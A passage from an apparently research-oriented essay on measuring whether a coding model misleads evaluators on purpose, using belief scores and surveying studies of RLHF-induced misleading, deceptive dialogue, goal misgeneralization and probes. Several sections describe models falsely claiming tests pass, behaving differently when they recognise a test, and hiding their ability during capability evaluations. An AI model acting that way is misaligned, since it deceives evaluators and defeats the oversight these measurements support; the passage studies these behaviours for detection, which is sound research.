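Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that a wrong list of options can be catastrophic in some cases. The example with three messages shows how. Suppose training has stopped the coding model from ever admitting failure, so that its only options are the bare claim and the hedge. Under the analyst's credences of 0.9 and 0.6, always hedging now means always choosing the less convincing message. With a sign added for direction, the score changes from 0.02 to −0.69. The model never admits failure in either case, but counting that admission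 as an option makes the model appear to nudge the evaluator's credence up, while leaving it out makes the model appear to push the credence down as far as possible.

### Is the score about the system or about the diagram?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better information would settle such matters. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese or this particular cheese, and the same question applies to goals about the evaluator's belief. A model's goal might be for the evaluator to believe that the code works, to believe it before Friday, or to believe it and credit the model. If these outcomes always occur together in the recorded sessions, the three goals predict the same messages and get the same score. An analyst can look for sessions in which only some of these outcomes occur, but there will always be another condition to add.

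That is true, but how much it matters depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to predict messages to evaluators working under a deadline needs to tell the first two goals apart, and can do so by including sessions without a deadline. Refinements that make no difference in any situation the model will face can stay unresolved.

Their objection about multiple agents is harder to answer. They imagine two mice in a grid, each smelling the cheese and watching where the other goes. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the other may be reasoning about it too. When each agent's decision depends on the other's, the causal graph contains loops, which the ordinary method for calculating probabilities can't handle. Game theory offers methods that can, but their computation grows exponentially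 with the number of possible decisions, and they require assumptions about what the agents know of each other.

A single coding session has no loop, because the model writes and then the evaluator reads. The loop appears over many sessions, as she learns how far to trust the model. If she knew its policy exactly and updated her beliefs perfectly, her average credence would equal the share of good tasks, whatever the model wrote. If half the tasks were good, a model that always claimed success would leave her credence at 0.5 every time, while an honest model would move it to 1 on the good tasks and 0 on the rest. No policy for writing messages could raise the average, so every policy would score zero. Lang and colleagues similarly observe that in training, if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the policy, J_obs equals J and the problem they study disappears, though they call this case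 unrealistic.

A causal influence diagram can't represent an evaluator whose trust changes as she gets to know the sender, because in the diagram her belief depends on the message she receives and not on the policy that produced it. The analyst has to hold her habits of trust fixed and ask how other messages would have changed her belief. The whole score can then depend on her response to a message she has never received. Suppose this model has only ever sent her claims of success, and she now gives them a credence of 0.5. If an admission of failure would lower her credence in success to 0.1, the model scores 0.69. If she would ignore an admission as well, it scores zero. The only way to find out is to send her one in an experiment. The problem mostly goes away when the evaluator is a language model with fixed weights, since its response to a message doesn't change as it receives more messages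 from the sender.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. They can accept the scores as one tool among others if researchers state their assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings, but they would prefer that researchers simulate interacting agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises.

MacDermott and colleagues already concede much of this by reading the score as evidence relative to the chosen variables, but their warning covers only part of the problem. The analyst chooses the target and how finely to sort messages, and a low score after an unlucky choice is a lack of evidence. But the analyst can't choose the evaluator's credence after a hedge. The analyst who scored the always-hedging model at 0.02 had plenty of evidence and misread it, while the model that always made the bare claim scored 1.10 without any evidence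 to support that score. Caution about low scores would not have caught the unsupported high score, but asking a few evaluators what they believed after reading each message probably would have.

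## Can the score tell strategy from a reinforced habit?

An analyst can measure every evaluator's credence correctly and still not know whether the coding model misleads as a strategy or out of habit. Suppose evaluators believed every claim of success during training. A model that aims to be believed then claims success on every task, and so does a model with a habit of ending on a positive line about tests. The two models follow the same policy on those tasks. MEG depends only on the policy and the environment, so both models get 0.69 nats for the goal of raising the evaluator's credence, and recording more sessions of the same kind won't distinguish them.

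MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation of MEG. The score measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the recorded situations, and it can change when those situations do. Even two almost identical policies can score very differently if different first moves lead them to spend time in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour well only in the original situations. They left this to future work, but a small version of such a test is easy to work out by hand.

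### A test with two kinds of evaluator

An experiment could use only flawed tasks and send half of them to trusting evaluators and half to sceptical ones. A trusting evaluator's credence that the work is correct is 0.9 after a claim of success and 0.1 after an admission of failure. The sceptical evaluators have learned that models claim success most readily when they have skipped the checks, so their credence after such a claim is 0.1. When a model admits that three tests fail, they assume that it worked carefully and that the tests are out of date, so their credence is 0.9. The coding model can see which kind of evaluator it faces.

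A strategist claims success to trusting evaluators and admits failure to sceptical ones, while a model acting from habit claims success to everyone.

To score the two models, the analyst adds the evaluator's type to the causal influence diagram as a chance variable, with one arrow to the model's decision and another to the evaluator's belief. The rest is ordinary MEG, with a single β for all cases. The more convincing message gains 0.8 with either type, so the best-fitting policy chooses it equally often with both. If s is the share of tasks on which the coding model sends the more convincing message, the score is

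$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{raise}}=\log 2-h(s),$$

where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. The strategist has s = 1 and scores 0.69. The habit has s = ½ and scores 0.

The table gives signed scores, which are negative when a policy does worse than random messages would.

| Policy on flawed tasks | Trusting evaluators only | Both types |
|---|---|---|
| Sends whatever raises credence | 0.69 | 0.69 |
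| Always claims success | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always admits failure | −0.69 | 0 |
| Sends whatever makes the belief accurate | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Using both types of evaluator also lets the test distinguish a model that always tells the truth from one whose goal is to give evaluators accurate beliefs. The second model would lie to a sceptic about flawed work, because claiming success would convince her that the work is flawed.

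Models between these extremes get intermediate scores. If a model makes false claims to 90% of trusting evaluators and 5% of sceptical ones, it scores 0.43. If it makes them to 89% of sceptical evaluators instead, it scores 0.00005.

The habit scores exactly zero only because the test is balanced. If 90% of the evaluators were trusting, a model that always claimed success would send the more convincing message nine times in ten and score 0.37. The two types of evaluator must also react equally strongly. If the sceptics' credence were 0.4 after a claim and 0.6 after an admission, the habit would gain more credence from the trusting half than it lost with the sceptical half, and it would score 0.15. An experimenter who had measured these reactions could restore the zero by using four sceptical evaluators for every trusting one.

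### Two ways to spoil the test

Guaranteeing an outcome, as in Ward and co-authors' test for behavioural intention, doesn't let MEG separate strategy from habit. Suppose the experimenter shows the evaluator the test log first, so that her credence is 0.1 whatever the message contains. No message can then influence her belief, and every policy scores zero. Mixing such cases with ordinary ones doesn't help. If half the flawed tasks go to trusting evaluators and half to evaluators whose belief is fixed, the strategist and the habit both score 0.35, all of it from the first half. The strategist may well stop making false claims once they have no effect, but this doesn't change its MEG score, because the goal of raising credence makes no prediction where credence can't move. The experimenter has to change which message raises the evaluator's credence, while ensuring that some message still does.

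The test also fails if the model can't see the evaluator's type. With equal numbers of trusting and sceptical evaluators, a claim and an admission both lead to an average credence of 0.5, so every policy scores zero again. With 70% trusting evaluators, a claim leads to an average of 0.66 and an admission to 0.34. The strategist then does best by always claiming success, so it scores 0.69, the same as the habit. The same thing happens if the experimenter gives a cue that the model is too weak to interpret, so a zero can also result from limited capability.

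### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this form on game-playing agents, with a coin in place of the evaluator's belief. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so heading for the coin and heading right were the same behaviour. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

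Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. On levels with the coin at the far right, that agent and the default agent would both run to the coin.

Ward and colleagues read these results as evidence about intention. The default agent still ran to the end when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent with more varied training no longer ran to the end, so it had intended to get the coin. They add that a full check isn't feasible because it would require guaranteeing every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin.

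The raw success rate would have been a poor guide to the agent's interest in coins. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from learning to avoid monsters and lava. An agent heading for the end of the level often collects the coin on the way, just as an always-claiming model often happens to say the convincing thing when most evaluators are trusting.

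Moving the coin didn't show whether the default agent was trying to move right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Similarly, a score of zero with two types of evaluator would show that raising credence doesn't explain the coding model's messages, but the model might still be pursuing something else, such as producing text that looks like the reports its training rewarded.

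Another of their games shows that agents can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. Agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. A coding model rewarded for approval could likewise keep trying to convince evaluators after their beliefs no longer affected approval.

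### Systems that would adapt

The suggestion to use interventions draws on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does count as one, since it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

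In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, choosing right gets it 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. Kenton and colleagues use "mechanism variables" to represent facts such as how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is likely to be. These variables determine how the ordinary variables respond to their causes. They look for a decision rule that responds to changes in these mechanisms, but stops responding when the decision no longer affects anything downstream.

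The mouse has to know about the change to adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on a policy, when it can still adapt, from later ones it is unaware of. The coding test can't reveal a strategy because hiding the evaluator's type leaves the model unaware of the intervention.

Their method can also distinguish ends from means. In the mouse example, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, then changes how slippery the ice is. The mouse no longer adapts, so it valued its position only as a means. For the coding model, the experimenter would make approval independent of whether evaluators believe the model, then change which messages they find convincing. If the model still adapts, being believed is one of its goals in itself, or at least a goal carried over from training, as it was for the agents in the key game.

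A reinforced habit is a borderline case under this definition. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy with frozen weights generally isn't an agent, because it won't adapt to a new environment without retraining, but that the training process and the policy together are one. They treat a thermostat similarly, since it won't change its behaviour if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. The coding model's habit may have formed because the line "all tests pass" convinced evaluators, and training with sceptical evaluators would have produced a different line. So the habit looks purposeful because of its history, and the whole system of training and model may count as directed at belief. But a developer who wants to predict what the deployed model will write needs to know about the frozen model alone.

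MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise the definition for relying on mechanism variables without specifying what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be drawn with or without them, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. The test with two types of evaluator has this ambiguity. If the type is an ordinary variable that the coding model observes, then "claim success to trusting evaluators, admit failure to sceptical ones" is a single rule that never adapts. If the type is a mechanism variable, the model switches rules when the mechanism changes. MEG gives a score of 0.69 whether the type is treated as an ordinary variable or a mechanism variable.

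MacDermott and colleagues also object that the older definition gives an all-or-nothing result. Like the test for behavioural intention, it treats a drop in false claims from 90% to 89% the same as a drop to 5%. MEG correctly gives the first drop a score near zero. But they concede that the older definition has an advantage on the point that matters most here, because it considers interventions from the start and MEG doesn't.

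### Making the habit a rival hypothesis

MEG compares a goal with random choice, and a model that always claims success is easy to distinguish from random choice whatever its reasons. One could instead compare the goal with a habit. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a comparison of this kind. Under the "device" hypothesis, a system maps inputs directly to outputs. Under the "agent" hypothesis, it chooses the best actions for some goal, apart from occasional lapses. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many candidates, and an observer who starts with even odds applies Bayes' rule:

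$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures assign to the observed outputs.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves had probability e^−18.0 under the device mixture and e^−37.5 under the agent mixture, so it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to 1. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to get to a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach.

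The same formulas work for the coding model. Let the habit hypothesis be that the model claims success at some fixed but unknown rate, and let the strategy hypothesis be that it sends the more convincing message at some fixed but unknown rate. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, a hypothesis gives a particular sequence of N messages, k of which are of the relevant kind, the probability

$$\frac{1}{(N+1)\binom{N}{k}}.$$

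With only trusting evaluators, claiming success is always the more convincing message, so k is the same under both hypotheses and the odds stay even however many reports there are. Suppose the experimenter collects ten reports to trusting evaluators and ten to sceptical ones. A strategist sends the more convincing message all 20 times but claims success only 10 times, so the probability of its reports is 1/21 under strategy and 1/(21 × 184,756) under habit. The odds are therefore about 185,000 to 1 for strategy. A model that claims success all 20 times produces the same odds for habit.

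This is more informative than a MEG score of zero, which a model sending random messages would also get. For random messages, the odds of strategy versus habit would usually stay fairly close to even.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the comparison of agents with devices. First, in a very simple setting, such as a single binary decision, describing a policy by its goal can't be shorter than describing the policy directly. The formula above is consistent with this, since a single message has a probability of one half under both hypotheses. Second, the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. Varying the evaluators answers much of this second objection, because a message that convinced evaluators by accident would have to keep convincing them after each change.

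*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in this way even in principle, since a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. That counts against a general detector of agents. The comparison for the coding model is more modest, because it tests only which of two stated hypotheses better predicts some messages.

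That limits what the odds can show. In another test, Langosco and colleagues applied the method to a small maze and got a probability of 0.9999 for "agent" both for a policy that found the goal wherever it was and for one that kept returning to where the goal used to be. The second policy was also pursuing something, though not the intended goal.

### Habits that respond to cues

A more complicated habit can pass the test. If training included both trusting and sceptical evaluators, reinforcement could have taught the model to claim success when a request sounds friendly and admit failure when it sounds wary, without considering what the reader will believe. This model would send the same messages as the strategist and score 0.69.

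Such a habit could arise even without sceptical evaluators in training. Many users ask a model to double-check its work, and training may have rewarded candid answers. If the experimenter introduces an evaluator as someone who distrusts claims of success, the model may admit failure because the prompt resembles those users' requests. The sentence that sets up the intervention can trigger a trained response, as in Ward and colleagues' translation example.

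Orseau and colleagues' method doesn't conclusively distinguish strategy from a reinforced habit either. If the habit can have one rate of claims for trusting evaluators and another for sceptical ones, the habit hypothesis gives the strategist's 20 messages a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121, compared with 1/21 for the strategy hypothesis. The odds for strategy fall from 185,000 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. Even with 100 messages to each type of evaluator, they reach only 51 to 1. Strategy keeps this advantage only because it has one unknown rate and the habit has two, and an observer who thought habits much more likely to begin with could reasonably disregard it.

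Using more types of evaluator would help if each type needed its own habit. With ten types and ten reports to each, a strategist would produce odds of about 257 million to 1 against a habit with ten separate rates. But a single cue, such as a wary tone, might cover all ten types, and then the habit would again need only two rates. Orseau and colleagues make a related point about the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board position, but a list of its weights would be enormous, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. They regard the thermostat as a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

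The experimenter can respond by introducing unfamiliar evaluators for whom the old cues no longer indicate the actual effects. One might write warmly but say that she treats claims of success as a warning sign. Another might sound suspicious but say that he always accepts such claims without checking. If half the evaluators fit the old pattern and half reverse it, a strategist still scores 0.69, while a habit keyed to tone scores zero. On the reversed half alone, the habit scores −0.69. The logic is the same as in the moved coin test, with the tone of the request replacing the wall.

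A defender of the habit explanation can always propose another cue, such as sentences about what an evaluator accepts. If the experimenter instead conveys the same information through the evaluator's past decisions, the defender can add those decisions to the list of cues. But a pattern that adapted to every change in what convinces the evaluator would not be a reinforced habit in the sense used here, because it would be adapting to its effect on the evaluator. The strategy and a sufficiently elaborate habit make the same predictions for evaluators the experimenter has tried and differ only for untried ones. A test therefore supports the strategy explanation only as far as its evaluators resemble those the model will meet.

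The game experiments give mixed evidence on how much variety in training an agent needs before it pursues the real target instead of a crude cue. In CoinRun, a little was enough. In a maze where the reward always lay near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the location as a cue until the region containing the reward was quite large. Developers may vary the evaluators when training the coding model to make it more robust. But if the model is still rewarded for the evaluators' approval, the variety might replace a crude habit of claiming success with a general skill at getting evaluators to believe it.

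### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises the test can lower its own score. Suppose a strategist wants to look honest to researchers, so it admits failure whenever it suspects an experiment. It already admits failure to sceptical evaluators, so only its messages to trusting evaluators change. If it recognises half of the test cases, it sends the more convincing message 75% of the time, and its score falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If it recognises 90% of them, the score is 0.005. If it recognises all of them, the score is zero, the same as for a model that always tells the truth or one that always claims success. Reading the messages would let the analyst distinguish the strategist from the model that always claims success, but not from the honest one.

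Recognizing the test can also raise a model's score. A model might treat a prompt about a reviewer's odd preferences as an exercise in tailoring a message to its reader, and tailor its answer to fit. It would then score 0.69 in the experiment even if reviewers' beliefs had no effect on its ordinary work.

Using real reviewers could make the model less likely to recognise a test. Some reviewers are more sceptical than others, so a developer could randomly assign them to coding sessions, let the model see each one's past comments, and score its reports on tasks that turn out to be flawed. If the same model scored 0.69 with real reviewers and zero in a staged version, the gap would suggest that it behaves differently in tests.

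However, real reviewers are much like the ones in training, so a habit triggered by familiar cues could still score well with them. Unfamiliar reviewers would expose such a habit, but they are also the most likely to seem artificial to the model. For example, an experimenter could use a friendly reviewer who distrusts every claim of success and is reassured by news of failing tests. She is useful because nobody like her appeared in training, but a capable model might infer from this that she isn't real.

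## What has been measured in language models so far?

No published study seems to have computed MEG for a language model with an evaluator's belief as the target. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2026 found none, though they could have missed one that used another name for the calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard apply the mouse example to a language model that may be trying to block administrator access to its weights, but only as a thought experiment.

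Several groups have measured something close to a belief score. Some measured how much a model's words mislead people, but didn't test whether that effect explains why the model produced those words. Others measured how fully a model pursues a goal, but the goals didn't involve anyone's beliefs.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model's wrong answers more believable. They used two models that were small for the time, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Programming students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing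 which was which.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. To keep the comparison fair, the last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

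These figures measure an effect on evaluators' beliefs, but they don't show that the model was optimising for that effect, and the programming result gives some reason to doubt that it was. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The reward did not depend on what any evaluator believed. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the program the model wrote for the same problem before this training passed 58.3% but tended to fail the evaluator's first test. A tendency to satisfy simple tests explains this at least as well as a strategy for being believed.

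The study also recorded something close to what a belief score needs, which is each evaluator's confidence that an output was correct, given as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. But Wen and colleagues warn against treating these answers as true probabilities, because they set the payments to discourage people from answering 50%. For programs, they paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 for one at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Anyone who leaned even slightly one way would therefore earn the most on average by claiming certainty. For example, someone who was 60% sure would average $5.80 by claiming certainty and $3.20 by answering 75%.

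### Following a listener's beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, put the listener's beliefs into the measure itself. One language model talks to another in a set role, such as a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. The situation consists of facts that are each true or false, and a language model estimates the listener's credence in each one from the dialogue so far. Belief misalignment is the growth in the listener's total error, divided by the number of messages n that the speaker sent:

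$$R=\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\right).$$

φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, and b₀ and b_n are the listener's credences at the start and end. The double bars mean the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. Suppose a house has no garage, and the seller's messages raise the buyer's credence in a garage from 0.5 to 0.9. If her other beliefs don't change, her error has grown by 0.4 over four messages, so the score is 0.1.

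Human raters largely agreed with this measure. On 60 dialogues, it had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.67 for asking a judge model whether each message was deceptive. (The paper's headline claim that models deceive in about 26% of turns appears to come from the judge model, whose average over the four tasks is 0.263.)

Across eight models that were not instructed to deceive, belief misalignment averaged 0.41 after rescaling to between 0 and 1. This average is hard to interpret because the raw score is negative when a conversation leaves the listener better informed. If the rescaling is linear over the whole range, 0.5 means no change in how well informed the listener is.

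Comparisons between models are easier to interpret. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.67. In a task where a nutritionist advises a patient, instruction tuning lowered the smaller Llama model's score from 0.44 to 0.13. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that models seem able to use deception as a goal-directed strategy when it is advantageous.

The pattern fits that reading, but the measure doesn't test it, because a seller that had sincerely misread its own fact sheet would raise the buyer's error just as much. The buyers also had no reason to suspect anything, so the experiment can't show whether a seller would change its claims for a listener who reacted differently. Belief misalignment, like the overestimation error behind deceptive inflation, measures the effect on the listener but not the reason for it.

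Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a model to keep belief misalignment low. In the house task, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, but its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The model could help calibrate a belief score because it was trained to keep the listener's beliefs accurate. If a method didn't score it higher on "make the belief accurate" than on "raise credence", that would be a reason to doubt the method.

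### Indifference to truth

A speaker can mislead without caring whether a claim is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth, and compares models before and after interventions such as RLHF. It also sorts misleading language into types, including the unverified claim, a confident statement made without evidence. "All tests pass" would be an unverified claim if nobody had run the tests.

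Indifference is a relation between what a model takes to be true and what it says, regardless of how the evaluator reacts. A coding model that claims success on every task is wholly indifferent, whether it does so from habit or because evaluators believe it. A model that reported the opposite of every test result would not be indifferent, because it would have to track the truth to invert it. A high index would therefore be a reason to compute a belief score, but couldn't replace one.

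### An intention score without a listener

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to measure intention directly, without telling the model to deceive. They gave 16 models puzzles about who can contact whom. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Lucy can contact Brenda" and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. The answer is yes if the chain is complete and no if one link is missing. Wu and colleagues assume that the two versions are equally difficult, so a model whose only goal is to answer correctly should do equally well on both.

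Their Deceptive Intention Score measures the gap:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{complete})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{broken})}+\log\frac{P(\text{no}\mid\text{complete, reversed})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{broken, reversed})}\right].$$

Each of the four probabilities is the chance of a correct answer. The reversed questions ask whether the first person *cannot* reach the last. A model biased toward answering "yes" gets more complete chains right in the first form and fewer in the second, so the bias cancels out. If a model gets 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones right in both forms, the score is log 1.5, or 0.41. Wu and colleagues call a positive score a tendency to fabricate links and a negative score a tendency to conceal them.

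Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can't confirm deception by itself, because it doesn't show that the model knows its answer is false. They therefore add a Deceptive Behavior Score. After asking about a broken chain, they ask about a shorter stretch of it that contains the same gap. This second score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, as though it knew about the gap when it answered the long one. It can't confirm deception by itself either, since the model might be guessing on the long question. Wu and colleagues argue that high values of both scores together are strong evidence of deception.

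For most models, both scores rose as the chains grew from 3 names to as many as 80, and models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other. The sign was also stable for a given model. OpenAI's o3-mini leaned towards concealing links, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro towards fabricating them. In a separate test, two models shifted towards fabrication when the user claimed a strong intuition that a path existed, but their behaviour scores barely changed.

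Ordinary limits on reasoning could produce much of this. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of losing its place at each link and answers "no" when it does. With 20 names, it gets 83% of complete chains and all broken chains right, so its intention score is −0.19. With 80 names, the score is −0.79. The model would seem to conceal more as the chains got longer, always in the same direction, even though it was only making mistakes. The assumption of equal difficulty fails here because losing its place makes the model's answer wrong only when the correct answer is "yes".

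The behaviour score doesn't flag that model, since it never gets a broken chain wrong. But suppose another model can follow up to 15 links and treats any longer chain as connected. With 20 names, it gets every complete chain right, every broken chain wrong, and every short follow-up question right. Its behaviour score is 1, the maximum, and its intention score is unbounded, even though it has no representation of a listener and doesn't detect that its answers about long broken chains are false.

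A belief score would need a listener whose credence depends on the answer. Without one, the intention score measures a tendency towards one kind of output. The invented models also show that an analyst has to know a model's abilities before inferring anything from its failures.

### Correcting for what the model can do

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures ability first. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, out of three to five blocks whose heights lie between 5 and 10 cm. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. To estimate its ability, the researchers give it a smaller task, which is to find the height of a single block, and record how far off it is. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.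 Goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where R is the height of the tower and "capable" refers to the simulated builder. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability would get it to 17 cm and it actually builds 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

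The researchers ran eight models, all since superseded, on this task and three others that involved planning and building. Most performed below their ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

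*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* also found that goal-directedness differs from performance. No model was perfect at planning and building two equal towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to using their full ability. GPT-4o was almost flawless at assembling a given tower but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so it received a lower goal-directedness score.

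Models kept roughly the same ranking across all four tasks, and the ranking mostly held in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling. Prompting made a moderate difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, it stayed well below its estimated ability.

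The same correction would distinguish a model that can't mislead from one that can but doesn't. In the balanced test with trusting and sceptical evaluators, the experimenter would first openly ask the coding model to pick the more convincing message, as an exercise. She would then observe which messages it sends in ordinary work, where nobody has asked it to convince anyone.

| Model | Picks the convincing message when asked | Sends it in ordinary work | Belief score (nats) | Corrected for ability |
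|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell what convinces | 50% | 50% | 0 | undefined |
| Weak, uses all its ability | 60% | 60% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Able, uses little of it | 95% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Able, always honest | 95% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second and third models have the same belief score, though the second misleads as well as it can and the third holds back most of its skill. The first and last models also share a score. The correction is undefined for the first model because the denominator is zero. This is the right result, because if a model lacks the skill to mislead, its ordinary work can't show whether it would.

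The third model's score of 0.22 doesn't necessarily show restraint, since models also use less than their full ability on harmless goals. An analyst could compare it with the same model's score on a task such as building towers. If the model used 90% of its ability there but 22% when the goal was to mislead, it would be holding back on misleading in particular. This comparison assumes that goal-directedness is fairly stable across tasks. So far, the ranking supports that assumption for block-stacking and little else.

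A harder problem is that testing the model's ability to mislead depends on its cooperation. If it deliberately chose unconvincing messages in the exercise, it would look unable to mislead. If it refused to take part, the analyst would have no estimate at all. This was mostly not a concern in the block-stacking study, because models had no obvious reason to hide how well they measure blocks.

### Reading a model's own picture of its situation

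A model may also do badly because it represents its situation incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues first tested how GPT-OSS-20B behaved with useless keys, then looked for its internal representation of its situation as it moved through grid worlds.

When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key did nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. However, over 97% of its moves were optimal, so the 75% is based on few moves, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. In another grid, one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, and the model picked it up in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A coding model could similarly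 tend to use phrases that usually accompany finished work.

They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to find out how the model represented the grid. The best probe identified about 70 to 75% of squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls but placed both the model's own position and the goal within two squares of the truth on average, even on the largest grids. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded from the model's activity. Those mistakes may reflect an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

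The decoded maps don't yet account for the model's moves better than the real grid does. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. The decoded maps scored higher when several candidate positions were allowed for the model and the goal, but this also gave each move more ways to count as optimal.

The evidence that the model uses the information the probes read is even weaker. The researchers used activation patching, copying in internal activity from runs in which they had moved the model or the goal. This changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Patching a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect.

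To measure intent in the same way, an analyst would have to decode whether the coding model believes its work is flawed and how convincing it expects each message to be. Knowing whether the model believes its work is flawed would help to distinguish lying about a failed test from misreading the log. Knowing how convincing it expects each message to be would let the analyst compute the belief score with the model's expectations instead of the evaluator's real credences. Both are harder to decode than the position of a square.

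Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it after a trigger. The probe did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model, whose misleading programs had emerged from ordinary training. That model may have had no internal sign of deceiving anyone, or the probe may have measured the wrong one.

### Data for a first belief score

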